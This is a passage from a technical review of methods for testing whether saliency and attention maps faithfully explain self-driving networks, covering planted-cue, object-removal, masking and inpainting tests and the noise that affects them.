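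The third row represents an engineer who has no images with the tag. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps are so similar that the engineer would notice nothing wrong. The other methods' maps differ more, but two sound networks trained from different random starts would also give somewhat different maps, and a clean image can't show that the difference comes from a tag. For the blurred background, the methods gave no reliable warning even when the examiner knew about the blur.

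Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling participants about possible cues in advance changed neither median. Participants rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, only when they had been told about the cues and also received scores for named concepts, such as the tag.

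*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the cue in the training images instead. In its experiment, networks learned to associate a small patch with dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell on it. In principle, tracing a decision back to training images could expose a roadside panel that isn't visible in the frame being inspected.

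### A planted cue in a steering network

Safaei and colleagues ran a planted-cue test on the steering network whose weights they had also randomised. They fine-tuned two copies of the network on images with a patch covering 4.9% of the frame, in the top-left part. For the first copy, the patch's brightness encoded the steering value, and the road no longer matched that value. For the second, the brightness was unrelated to steering, so the network still had to use the road.

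They confirmed the result before computing any maps. The first copy's output correlated at 0.99 with the value encoded in the patch, and its standard deviation was only 0.011 when the road changed and the patch stayed the same. The second copy's output correlated at 0.92 with the original network's output.

On 60 new frames, Safaei and colleagues then set the patch to encode the original network's own steering value, so that all three networks would steer in much the same way. The agreement in output with the original was 0.66 for both copies, on a scale where 1 means identical. The measure is

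$$\exp\!\big(-|\theta_1-\theta_2|/0.2\big)$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two steering values. A score of 0.66 corresponds to a difference of about 0.08, which is a fairly loose match, given that the maps show what it takes to shift the steering by 0.1. But it is equally loose for both copies, so the output doesn't reveal which one uses the patch. The maps do:

| Network | Attribution on the patch, relative to its area | Share of all attribution | Distance from the original's map |
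|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 times | about 4% | – |
| Copy that uses the road | 0.7 times | about 3% | 0.00023 |
| Copy that uses the patch | 3.5 times | about 17% | 0.00049 |

In all 60 frames, the patch received more than twice as much attribution from the patch copy as from the road copy. This separation is much clearer than in the watermark experiment, and the patch's edges can't explain it, since all three networks received the same images.

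The map is still far from correct, because about 83% of the patch copy's attribution lies outside the patch even though that copy barely responds to the road. One likely reason is Adam, the optimiser used to search for the altered image. Its first steps are about equally large for every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so pixels with almost no effect on the steering also change. An engineer who didn't know about the patch would see a brighter corner, but most of the attribution would be elsewhere in the map.

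The patch was also in an easy place, away from the road, and Safaei and colleagues leave other positions to future work. They could not build a comparable test for their other two networks, which mark the drivable area and the lane lines in an image. Instead, they added a cue to the images and found that the saliency maps changed more as the cue got stronger. But they point out that any growing disturbance would have this effect.

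### Does the same output mean the same evidence?

To compare real scenes with simulated ones, Safaei and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of real street recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of its drives in a simulator, frame by frame and from the same camera position. They trained ten image generators to produce street scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI from maps that label each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. They then gave each real frame and its ten generated versions to three networks, one each for steering, drivable area and lane lines. With 96 frames, this gave 2,880 comparisons.

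For each comparison they measured how well the outputs agreed and how far apart the two maps were. To get the distance, they averaged each map M down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and took the mean squared difference:

$$D=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M_{\text{real},p}-\tilde M_{\text{generated},p}\big)^2$$

If networks that give the same output also use the same parts of the image, then high agreement in output should go with a small distance D, and the rank correlation between the two should be strongly negative. It wasn't:

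| Network | Correlation, 96 main frames | Correlation, 60 frames from other scenes | Agreement on D between two attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the generated image looked close to its target and the outputs agreed comparatively well, but the saliency maps were comparatively far apart. If output agreement and map agreement were independent, the figure would be 13.5%. Safaei and colleagues conclude that similar outputs don't establish that the evidence used was similar.

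The near-zero correlations for steering and lane lines could hide a real connection, because D is a noisy measurement for these two networks (last column of the table). For the scenes outside the main set, they computed D a second time with plain gradient maps, and the two versions hardly agree on which comparisons show a large change. That much noise would weaken D's correlation with anything. If both versions measure the same thing with independent errors, a reliability of 0.13 shrinks a true correlation of −0.6 to about −0.6 × √0.13, or −0.2. For the drivable area, the two versions agree well and the correlation is still weak, so the conclusion is best supported there.

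The correlations also call for caution because most of the generated images didn't preserve the output. With the simplest generator, the average agreement in steering was 0.36, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.2, twice the shift that the maps explain. The correlations therefore mostly describe pairs with different outputs and are weaker evidence about pairs a test engineer would accept as equivalent.

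The planted-cue test gives a rough idea of how large the changes are. For steering, the average distance between the maps of real and generated frames was between 0.00024 and 0.00036, depending on the generator. This is at least as large as the distance between the maps of the original and the road copy, but smaller than the distance for the patch copy. Poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to receive less weight in the generated images, although Safaei and colleagues advise caution with small objects, which fill only a few cells of the grid.

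### From synthetic scenes to real roads

A saliency method's test results in a simulator may not hold on real roads, for two reasons. The network may use different parts of the real scene, which changes the correct saliency map. Or it may use the same parts, but the method may handle real textures and lighting worse, as the stadium photographs and the brain scans suggest.

Research on simulated driving tests gives no reason to assume that verdicts reached in simulation hold for real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. It cites evidence that only some failures found in simulation recur on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of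 the main kinds of difference: what the sensors record, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to single camera images, three networks, ten generators and a few Virtual KITTI scenes. They make no claims about video, other sensors or planned paths. They advise against using the distance D to rank individual generators. They consider a large D a possible reason to reject or investigate a simulated test, but say a small D removes only one of several doubts about the test and doesn't show that the car is safe.

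The paired images in KITTI and Virtual KITTI would allow a direct test of whether scores on simulated frames carry over to real ones. An experimenter could paste the same patch into both frames of each pair, train one steering network to rely on it, and then change the patch to confirm that the network relies on it equally in both. The correct saliency map would then mark the same pixels in both frames. If a method put 17% of its attribution on the patch in the simulated frames and 5% in the real ones, the simulated score would overstate the real one by 12 percentage points. The experimenter should also place the patch on and beside the road, where real frames contain more detail that a method could confuse with it than in a corner of the sky.

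## Do highlighted objects change the driving plan when altered?

An experimenter who plants a cue knows what a correct saliency map looks like, but only in scenes built for the purpose. In ordinary traffic, an engineer can alter the objects that a map highlights and measure any change in the plan. If the network relies on a car, deleting or moving that car should change the steering, speed or path by more than the noise floor.

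### Early tests

Bojarski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PilotNet in 2017. They defined the salient region as the pixels that VisualBackProp scored above a threshold, widened it by 30 pixels and treated the rest as background. Then they shifted the salient region, the background or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

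The experiment measures the steering output, which VisualBackProp never uses, so it supplies evidence that the map alone can't. But the widening is a problem because it turns a single highlighted pixel into a patch 61 pixels wide, and PilotNet's input is only 66 pixels high and 200 wide. If Bojarski and colleagues widened the region at that resolution, four highlighted pixels spaced evenly across the middle of the image would make most of it count as salient. Shifting most of the image will have nearly the same effect as shifting all of it. Shifting a randomly placed region of the same size would have been a useful control.

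Because of the widening, the test also can't separate neighbouring cues. For the network that steers by the kerb while its map marks the lane line, the widened region would probably include the kerb. The steering would then follow the shift, and the map would pass even though it marks the wrong cue.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested highlighted regions one at a time. Their steering network divides the image into a 10 by 20 grid and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by its weight before computing the steering. To find separate regions, Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over several frames, more densely where attention was high, and grouped the points into clusters. They outlined each cluster, set the pixels inside to zero and ran the network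 again.

Kim and Canny found that 62% of attended regions in one set of recordings and 58% in another were spurious, meaning that masking them had no significant effect on the network's output. They expected something like this because attention has to pass on anything that might matter, such as roadside bushes where a sign could stand, and later layers then determine whether it does. A highlighted region may therefore have no effect on the output.

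Their test only covers regions that received attention, so it can identify regions that were wrongly highlighted but not important regions that were missed. It also measures how much less accurate the steering prediction becomes when a region is masked. If masking a region changed the steering prediction without making it less accurate, that region could count as spurious even though the network depended on it.

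The extent of the attention also depended on a training setting. Kim and Canny trained versions of the network with a penalty that encourages attention to more of the image, using penalty weights of 0, 10 and 20. The attention maps became broader as the weight increased, while the average steering error on new recordings from one dataset stayed between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees. A broad map therefore doesn't show whether the driving task requires so much of the scene.

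Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) removed objects from the input of ChauffeurNet, a planner at Waymo. The planner receives drawings of the road from above, with vehicles as boxes, so the researchers could leave an object out without damaging the rest of the picture. They ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The planner behaved correctly in all of them.

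Bansal and colleagues checked the stop signs because ChauffeurNet also receives the car's past positions, and a planner trained on human driving can learn to stop only when those positions show that the car is already slowing down. To discourage this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. The test suggests that this worked for stop signs, although 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence, if the scenarios are independent).

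The ChauffeurNet test shows that the plan depends on two kinds of object, but it used no saliency map, so it does not show whether one would have highlighted them. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose attention maps" that did not make the planner easier to interpret.

### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared a planner's attention with its own response to removal on a much larger scale. They generated more than 80,000 scenes on two CARLA maps, with PlanT 2.0 driving the car and the traffic simulator SUMO moving everything else. In each scene they deleted one object at a time from PlanT's input and recorded the new planned speed and path. The relevance of object o is

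$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}}-v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Here v_ref is the planned speed with all objects present, v_o is the planned speed without object o, and ADE_o is the average distance between the points of the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If deleting a slow car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres on average, the two ratios are 2 and 0.2, so R is 2 and the car is relevant.

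The denominators are noise floors. PlanT's output changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at their 99th percentile. The floors are fairly high, since an object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) counts as irrelevant unless it also affects the path.

They scored each object's attention with Last (the final layer's weights), Sum (all weights added) and Rollout (the layers multiplied together). They then ranked the objects by score and divided each score by the next one down. The first object whose ratio exceeded a threshold β, and every object ranked above it, counted as relevant according to attention. With invented scores of 8, 7, 3 and 2.8, the ratios are 1.14, 2.33 and 1.07. A β of 1.1 selects only the top object, a β of 2 selects the top two, and a β of 3 selects nothing.

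Last had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Sum found more of the relevant objects, and Rollout made fewer false selections, probably because multiplication favours objects that receive attention in many layers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez break down the results for Sum by type of road:

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
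|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use β = 1.1, where Sum has its highest overall recall, and the precision figures use β = 2.0, where it has its highest overall precision. A user who has to choose one threshold therefore can't expect to get both sets of figures. The dash means that no straight single-lane scene in the dataset had more than one relevant object.

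In the simplest scenes, attention almost always selects the object that affects the plan, but when it selects a single object, that object is irrelevant nearly three quarters of the time. Both results would follow if attention always selected the car ahead. For example, if 1,000 scenes each had a car ahead and deleting it changed the plan in 280 of them, this method would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 28%. Recall doesn't reflect the irrelevant selections because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculate it only over scenes with at least one relevant object, which excludes scenes where the car ahead is too distant or too fast to affect the plan.

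They suspect that PlanT 2.0 learned this tendency from its expert, PDM-Lite, which reacts to the object ahead. In one of their intersection scenes, attention selects a car ahead that is already leaving the intersection and misses the car crossing PlanT's path.

Precision is higher at intersections (52%) than on a straight road (28%), but more of the surrounding cars affect the plan at intersections, so a selection is more likely to be right by chance. The two figures are therefore not a fair comparison of how well attention works in each setting. It would help to know how a simple rule, such as selecting the nearest car ahead, scores in the same scenes.

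Lusvarghi and Gozalvez take the recall of about 48% with two relevant objects as evidence that attention has trouble identifying several relevant objects, but the selection threshold could also explain it. With β = 1.1, the rule selects only the top object whenever its score is more than 10% above the next, which limits recall to 50% when two objects are relevant. All three recall values lie just below that limit. If the rule had selected exactly one object every time, that object would have been relevant in 95% to 97% of these scenes. Attention may well have ranked the other relevant object second, but the threshold excluded it. Their example of two slow cars blocking both lanes, where attention selects only the car in PlanT's own lane, fits either explanation. Checking how often the two relevant objects occupy the top two ranks would show which explanation is right.

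The scoring method may also put attention at a disadvantage. Relevance is the larger of the effects on speed and path, but the attention score consists mostly of path terms, even when a car affects only the speed. A fairer test would compare the attention of the speed waypoints with the change in speed, and the attention of the path points with the change in path.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compare how much relevant objects stand out. In scenes where all three methods found every relevant object, they divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. Some of that gap follows from how the scores are defined, because removing an irrelevant object changes almost nothing, while attention weights are never exactly zero. Squaring the attention scores would widen their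 ratios without changing how the objects rank.

None of this explains the low precision. When a single object is selected at β = 2.0, it has more than twice the attention of any other, yet on straight roads removing it still leaves the plan within the noise floor in about three out of four cases. The removal test has flaws, such as missing two cars that each block the way because removing one leaves the other in place, but these can hardly explain so many false selections on a road where at most one object is relevant.

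### Why earlier tests favoured attention

Earlier evidence for PlanT's attention came from tests with other reference standards. Renz and colleagues reported a 97% driving score for a rule-based expert that saw only the vehicle to which PlanT gave the most attention. This expert brakes for only one vehicle at a time, so the test can't penalise attention for missing a second relevant object.

Renz and colleagues ran the same test on PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that has no attention weights. They removed each vehicle from its input, measured how much its waypoints changed, and showed the expert the vehicle with the largest effect. The expert kept about 83% of its score. This ranking comes directly from PlanCNN's response to removal, so it would be close to perfect by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's standard. It scored lower here because PlanCNN sometimes depends on the wrong vehicle, which makes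 the expert drive badly. The test therefore penalizes a faithful explanation when the planner is flawed.

*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) used human judgement instead. The researchers showed 409 short videos of simulated driving, seen from above, to 188 people who reported having a US driving licence. The participants marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car at the end of the video. At least five people saw each video, and an object counted as important if three or more marked it.

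Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as support for attention, but the support is weak. Gupta and colleagues report average precision, which is high when the important objects come first in a ranking. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, well above the 0.159 for treating every object as equally important, but ranking objects by their distance from the car scored 0.630. Distance had done far worse than attention in Renz and colleagues' test, so which method does better depends on the standard used.

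Removal scored even lower against the human labels, at 0.466. Gupta and colleagues applied it to LAV, a planner that uses lidar, by deleting the lidar points inside each vehicle's box. The low score makes sense because people also marked vehicles that might become dangerous, whereas removal finds only those that affect the current plan. When Gupta and colleagues also considered what would happen if vehicles braked hard, sped up or changed lanes, and ranked pedestrians by distance, the score rose to 0.710.

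In one scene that Gupta and colleagues list as a failure, deleting a truck made LAV plan to slow down. They attribute this to an error in LAV's predicted trajectory. The result is still useful for explaining LAV, because it shows that the plan depends on the truck, so a faithful saliency map should mark the truck.

The expert, human and removal tests can pick out different cars at the same junction. Suppose one car crosses PlanT's path, another waits at the give-way line, and PlanT mistakenly matches its speed to a third that is driving away. The expert needs to see the crossing car, and people would probably mark the waiting car as well. Removal would identify the car driving away, because PlanT responds to it. Attention concentrated on the crossing car would score well against the expert, reasonably well against people and badly against removal, and all three results could be correct.

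The networks also differ. Renz and colleagues tested the original PlanT, which collects all the information for its waypoints in one internal item, and read that item's attention weights. PlanT 2.0 has a separate item for each of its 28 output points. Running the removal test on the original PlanT would show whether the newer design accounts for part of the disagreement.

### Moving objects instead of removing them

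Deleting an object shows whether the plan depends on its presence, but not whether the network takes its position into account. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this on PlanT 2.0 by moving the roadworks whose cones trigger its reaction. When the roadworks were in the opposite lane, PlanT still planned a path as if avoiding an obstacle in its own lane. It also reacted when the roadworks were moved to the right, out of its way. A saliency map that marked the cones would be correct in all of these scenes, but it would not show an engineer when PlanT was reacting to roadworks outside its path.

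This case also shows that gradients and removal can give different results. If PlanT's path depends on whether the cones exist but hardly at all on where they stand, the gradient with respect to their position is close to zero. A gradient map over the object list would then not highlight the cones, even though deleting them changes the plan completely. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of moving the cones slightly and removal measures the effect of taking them away.

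PlanT 2.0 relies partly on the car's own rotation, not only on objects around it. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic, so that it had to wait, and then rotated it in steps. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. The expert in the training data pulls out only when the road is clear, so PlanT had learned to treat the car's rotation as a sign that it could go. The researchers conclude that PlanT ignores the scene once it has begun to pull out.

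If so, deleting the oncoming cars should change the plan while the car points straight ahead but have little effect once it has turned. A faithful saliency map would highlight the oncoming cars in the first case but not the second, when a collision is most likely. Attention weights on the objects could not identify the rotation as the cause, because PlanT receives it only through the positions and headings of everything around the car.

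Testing an object at a single distance can also be misleading. In another scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of PlanT, which plans to slow down more and more as it approaches. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the vehicle less than 6 metres away, PlanT instead planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Its training data contained no vehicle that pulled out so late. A removal test at 10 metres would probably show that the parked vehicle is highly relevant, while one at 5 metres might show that it is irrelevant. An engineer should therefore repeat the test over a range of positions before saying that a planner responds to a kind of object.

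### From object lists to camera images

The results for PlanT's attention don't apply to gradient maps of camera images, because an object with a large attention weight can have a gradient near zero if later layers don't use the information from it. The 27.9% precision of attention therefore doesn't show how well integrated gradients or Grad-CAM work, and a higher precision wouldn't either.

The inputs differ too, since a camera image has no separate entry for each car. To compare a pixel map with the effect of removing an object, the experimenter has to either add up the scores within each object's outline, which favours large objects, or average them, which favours small ones. Removing a car from the image also means painting in whatever was behind it.

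The procedure does carry over: one chooses a single output, measures its noise floor, alters objects one at a time, and compares the effects with the map's scores in different kinds of scene. The comparison should include a simple rule based on distance or position, because a map that always marks the car ahead looks excellent on a straight, otherwise empty road. For methods that themselves work by removal, agreement with a removal test is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues, for example, choose the regions of their maps partly by how much the trajectory changes when those regions are blanked out.

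In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) carried out the removal step on camera images. They studied Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia driving model that combines a vision-language model with a trajectory generator. From 210 nuScenes street scenes, they made about 3,000 altered images, each with one object replaced by realistic background. They gave the model one front-camera image at a time, averaged its sampled trajectories and measured how far the average moved when an object was removed.

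Removing a traffic light moved the trajectory by 0.48 metres on average, compared with 0.35 metres for a car, even though traffic lights cover few pixels. Among the lights whose colour Panda and colleagues could detect, red ones had more than three times the effect of green ones. These averages match what a driver would expect, but the rankings of objects within scenes were unstable. Only 39.7% of the three most influential objects stayed in the top three when the researchers repeated the runs with other random seeds. They consider the patterns for whole classes of object reliable, but not the attribution to individual objects. A saliency map of one Alpamayo decision could therefore agree with the removal ranking from one run and disagree with the ranking from the next.

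*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests models that state a reason for their plan in words. It removes the object named in the reason from the image, reruns the model and measures the change in trajectory. It then compares this with the change caused by blanking the camera, which gives a fixed scale for judging the object's effect. If removing a pedestrian moves the trajectory by 0.6 metres and blanking the camera moves it by 3 metres, the pedestrian's effect is 20% of the camera's. If blanking the camera hardly moves the trajectory either, the model is probably planning from the vehicle's recent motion, which the test leaves unchanged, and no saliency map of the image could explain much of the plan.

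## How reliable is removing or masking as the reference?

When PlanT 2.0's attention disagreed with its response to removing an object, the comparison counted removal as correct. That is a sensible default because removal measures the planner's own output. But a saliency map can disagree with a removal test and still be right, because the measured change also depends on what fills the gap, on random variation between runs, and on which other objects could have caused the same plan.

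### Masking judged by masking

*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares four attribution methods on three driving networks. Each network receives two consecutive camera frames and outputs whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM score pixels. The fourth method, occlusion, masks the box around a whole object, such as a car or traffic light.

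To grade a map, they masked the highest-scoring parts of the image and used the F1 score to measure how well the predicted actions still matched those for the intact image (1 means identical). They repeated this with masks covering 1% to 60% of the image and took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means the masks disrupted the prediction more, which they count as higher faithfulness.

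| Network | Object occlusion | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

Object occlusion performed best on all three networks, and Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues conclude that object-level maps are more faithful than pixel maps. They also concede that the method and the score align. Occlusion ranks an object first because masking it changes the prediction a lot, so masking it again during grading has a similarly large effect.

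Occlusion was still not guaranteed to win. It masks one object at a time, while the grading masks several together, so it can lose when objects interact. But its advantage makes the narrow margins hard to interpret. On LRCN-18, occlusion beat integrated gradients by 1.07, an average F1 difference of about 0.02 over the curve.

The masks also differ in shape. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues compared the methods at equal masked area, but an object map hides a car behind a solid box, whereas a pixel map may hide scattered points and leave the car recognisable. Masking randomly chosen objects would show how much of the gap between object maps and pixel maps comes from the boxes rather than from the ranking of the objects.

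*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on two masking scores. Deletion removes pixels from highest to lowest score and records how fast the output falls, while insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order and records how fast it rises. Good results on these scores show that the training worked but add little independent evidence of faithfulness. A fairer test uses an intervention that the method has never used. Occlusion, for example, could be tested by moving cars instead of covering them, or by planting a cue.

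### What a blank patch does

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises the general objection that an image with a deleted region no longer resembles the data the network was trained on. Suppose a network brakes for the car ahead, and a tester covers that car with a grey rectangle. If the network mistakes the rectangle for the back of a lorry, it will keep braking, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the car didn't matter. On an empty road, the same rectangle might cause braking and make a stretch of asphalt seem important.

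The choice of patch can decide the result, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found with a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches of each scan in order of saliency, 5% at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. Lower is better. They repeated the test with four kinds of replacement:

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
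|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans. Attention masking, which works only in transformers, leaves the image unchanged and stops the network from passing on any information from the patch.

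With black patches, random deletion hurt the network almost as much as deletion guided by the best map, and HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat random deletion. A black patch probably disrupts the network wherever it is placed, so a test that used only black patches would have made all these maps look nearly worthless.

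The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the numbers won't carry over to driving. But any masking test should include a random baseline, because without one, a poor score could come from either the saliency map or the mask.

In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) compared three replacements on a transformer that predicts which of four driving actions are possible in a street scene. They masked the top-scoring 20% of patches in each of 1,000 images by painting the patches in the image's average colour, by setting their internal representations to zero, or by attention masking. Their own method came first each time, and the same two methods came fifth and sixth. The order in between changed with each replacement, and a method that combines attention with integrated gradients came second, then third, then fourth.

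The choice of replacement mattered less here, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues avoided black patches. They point out that black may be an extreme value rather than a neutral one for a network that receives rescaled pixel values. They included no random ranking and gave no error margins, and some neighbouring methods differ by less than 0.1%.

### Inpainting and retraining

Inpainting uses a generative model to replace an object with a plausible background. The result looks natural, but traces of the object can remain, such as a shadow or the glow of brake lights on a wet road.

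*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes a careful way to limit such traces. The researchers had five people rate the output of three removal tools from 1 to 5. ObjectClear, which can also erase shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then removed each object from every camera view and frame where it was visible, and discarded scenes where some trace still revealed it. When they reran the driving models, none of the written reasons still treated the removed object as present. This check is useful because it relies on the network under test rather than a human viewer.

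Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used an independent object detector instead. Their procedure, the Check-Up, removes a pedestrian from a real street image and measures how far the planned path moves. The detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted inpainted patches onto empty road to measure the effect of the editing itself, which was 5% to 17% of the removal effect.

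Most of the measured effect therefore comes from the pedestrian's absence. But this bound is for pedestrians near the car's path, and objects with less influence on the plan are harder to test. If removing a pedestrian moves the plan by 0.40 metres, the artefact may account for 0.02 to 0.07 metres of that. If removing another object moves the plan by only 0.05 metres, a flaw in the painting might explain the whole change. Empty asphalt is also easy to paint, so the artefact could be larger for a pedestrian in front of a shop window.

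A different remedy is to train a new network on the masked images. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that does this, in which several attribution methods performed close to random. For a steering network, it would work as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of every training and test image.
2. Mask the top-scoring 10% of each image.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the masked images.
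4. Compare its steering error with the original network's. A large increase counts in favour of the attribution method.

The new network is trained on masked images, so masked test images no longer differ from its training data. But the test now measures a different network from the one the maps explain. In the earlier example, the original network steers by the kerb on streets where kerb and lane line always run parallel, so a correct map marks the kerb. When the kerb is masked in every image, the new network learns to steer by the lane line and does just as well, so the correct map gets the worst possible score.

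The new network can also learn from the shape of the masks, since a mask with the outline of a car shows where the car is. Retraining therefore measures which pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks, and these can differ from the pixels the original network used. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since testing four attribution methods at five mask sizes requires 20 training runs.

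### Do the rankings survive a second run?

Some planners give a different answer each time they run. Alpamayo 1, for example, samples its trajectories from random noise set by a seed. Panda and colleagues repeated the object-removal test from their Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA) on the 210 nuScenes scenes with three seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 34.1% moved by at most two places.

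All three runs used the same trained model with the same weights. The instability is therefore separate from any variation between retrained networks.

Panda and colleagues don't specify whether the 5.7% counts objects that kept their rank in all three runs or between pairs of runs. The scenes contain about 15 removed objects on average, so if the rankings were random, an object would have the same rank in two given runs about 1 time in 15 (6.7%) and in all three about 1 time in 225 (0.4%). The 5.7% is therefore far better than chance if it covers all three runs, but no better than chance if it compares pairs. The result for the top three is clearer, because the 39.7% of objects that stayed there is above chance either way (about 20% for two runs and 4% for three).

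Exact rank is also a strict measure. Removing a car moved the trajectory by less than 5.4 centimetres in a quarter of cases, and the order among objects with such small effects hardly matters. Ignoring effects below a noise floor, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did for PlanT 2.0, would eliminate many of these swaps.

Panda and colleagues take the instability as a sign that Alpamayo rarely depends on a single object. They suggest it may combine several cues, such as a person on the crosswalk and two red lights. That may well be true, but the instability is weak evidence for it. If Alpamayo relied on many objects, each one's effect would be small. But the weights don't change between runs, so even small effects would be the same each time if averaged over enough trajectories. The unstable ranks show that the measurement is too noisy for effects of this size, whatever made them small.

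More samples would help to separate the two explanations. If the position at some moment varies between sampled trajectories with standard deviation s, and each average uses K independent samples, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

in each direction. With s = 1 metre and K = 10 (both invented), that is 0.45 metres, more than the 0.35 metres by which removing a car moved Alpamayo's trajectory on average. With K = 1,000 it is 0.045 metres. If the rankings settle as K grows, sampling noise was the main problem.

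Noise also inflates the averages, because a distance can't be negative. Removing a fire hydrant moved the trajectory by 0.54 metres on average, more than removing a traffic light, and in one scene a tennis racket was the most influential object. There were only 17 hydrants, so a few noisy scenes could explain their high average, but Alpamayo might also depend on hydrants. Rerunning the model on each unedited image with new seeds would give a noise floor for every scene, and any hydrant whose removal moves the trajectory by more than that would be worth examining.

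Another remedy is to run the original and the edited image with the same seed, so that much of the noise cancels, and then average over several seeds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports comparisons paired this way.

The test conditions may have added to the instability. Alpamayo normally receives four frames from each of several cameras, but Panda and colleagues set every camera except the front one to zero and supplied a single still image. This isolates the edited view but gives the model an unusual input. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* reports that blanking the cameras of two Alpamayo models moved their trajectories by about 3.2 and 3.3 metres on average, roughly nine times the effect of removing a car in Panda and colleagues' test. The disturbance was probably smaller with the front camera still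 on, but nobody has measured it.

The nuScenes recordings are a further complication. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026), in *BADAS-3.0*, compared their own driving model with Alpamayo 2 Super, a later version of Alpamayo, by the error of the best of six predicted paths. On the cameras that both models were trained on, their errors were similar, at 0.93 and 0.96 metres. Across five datasets, Alpamayo's error averaged 1.69 metres and the other model's 0.95, and most of the gap came from nuScenes and two other datasets with cameras that were new to both models. These figures measure accuracy, not variation between seeds, but they are a reason to repeat the removal test with the cameras Alpamayo was built for.

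### A change that should not matter

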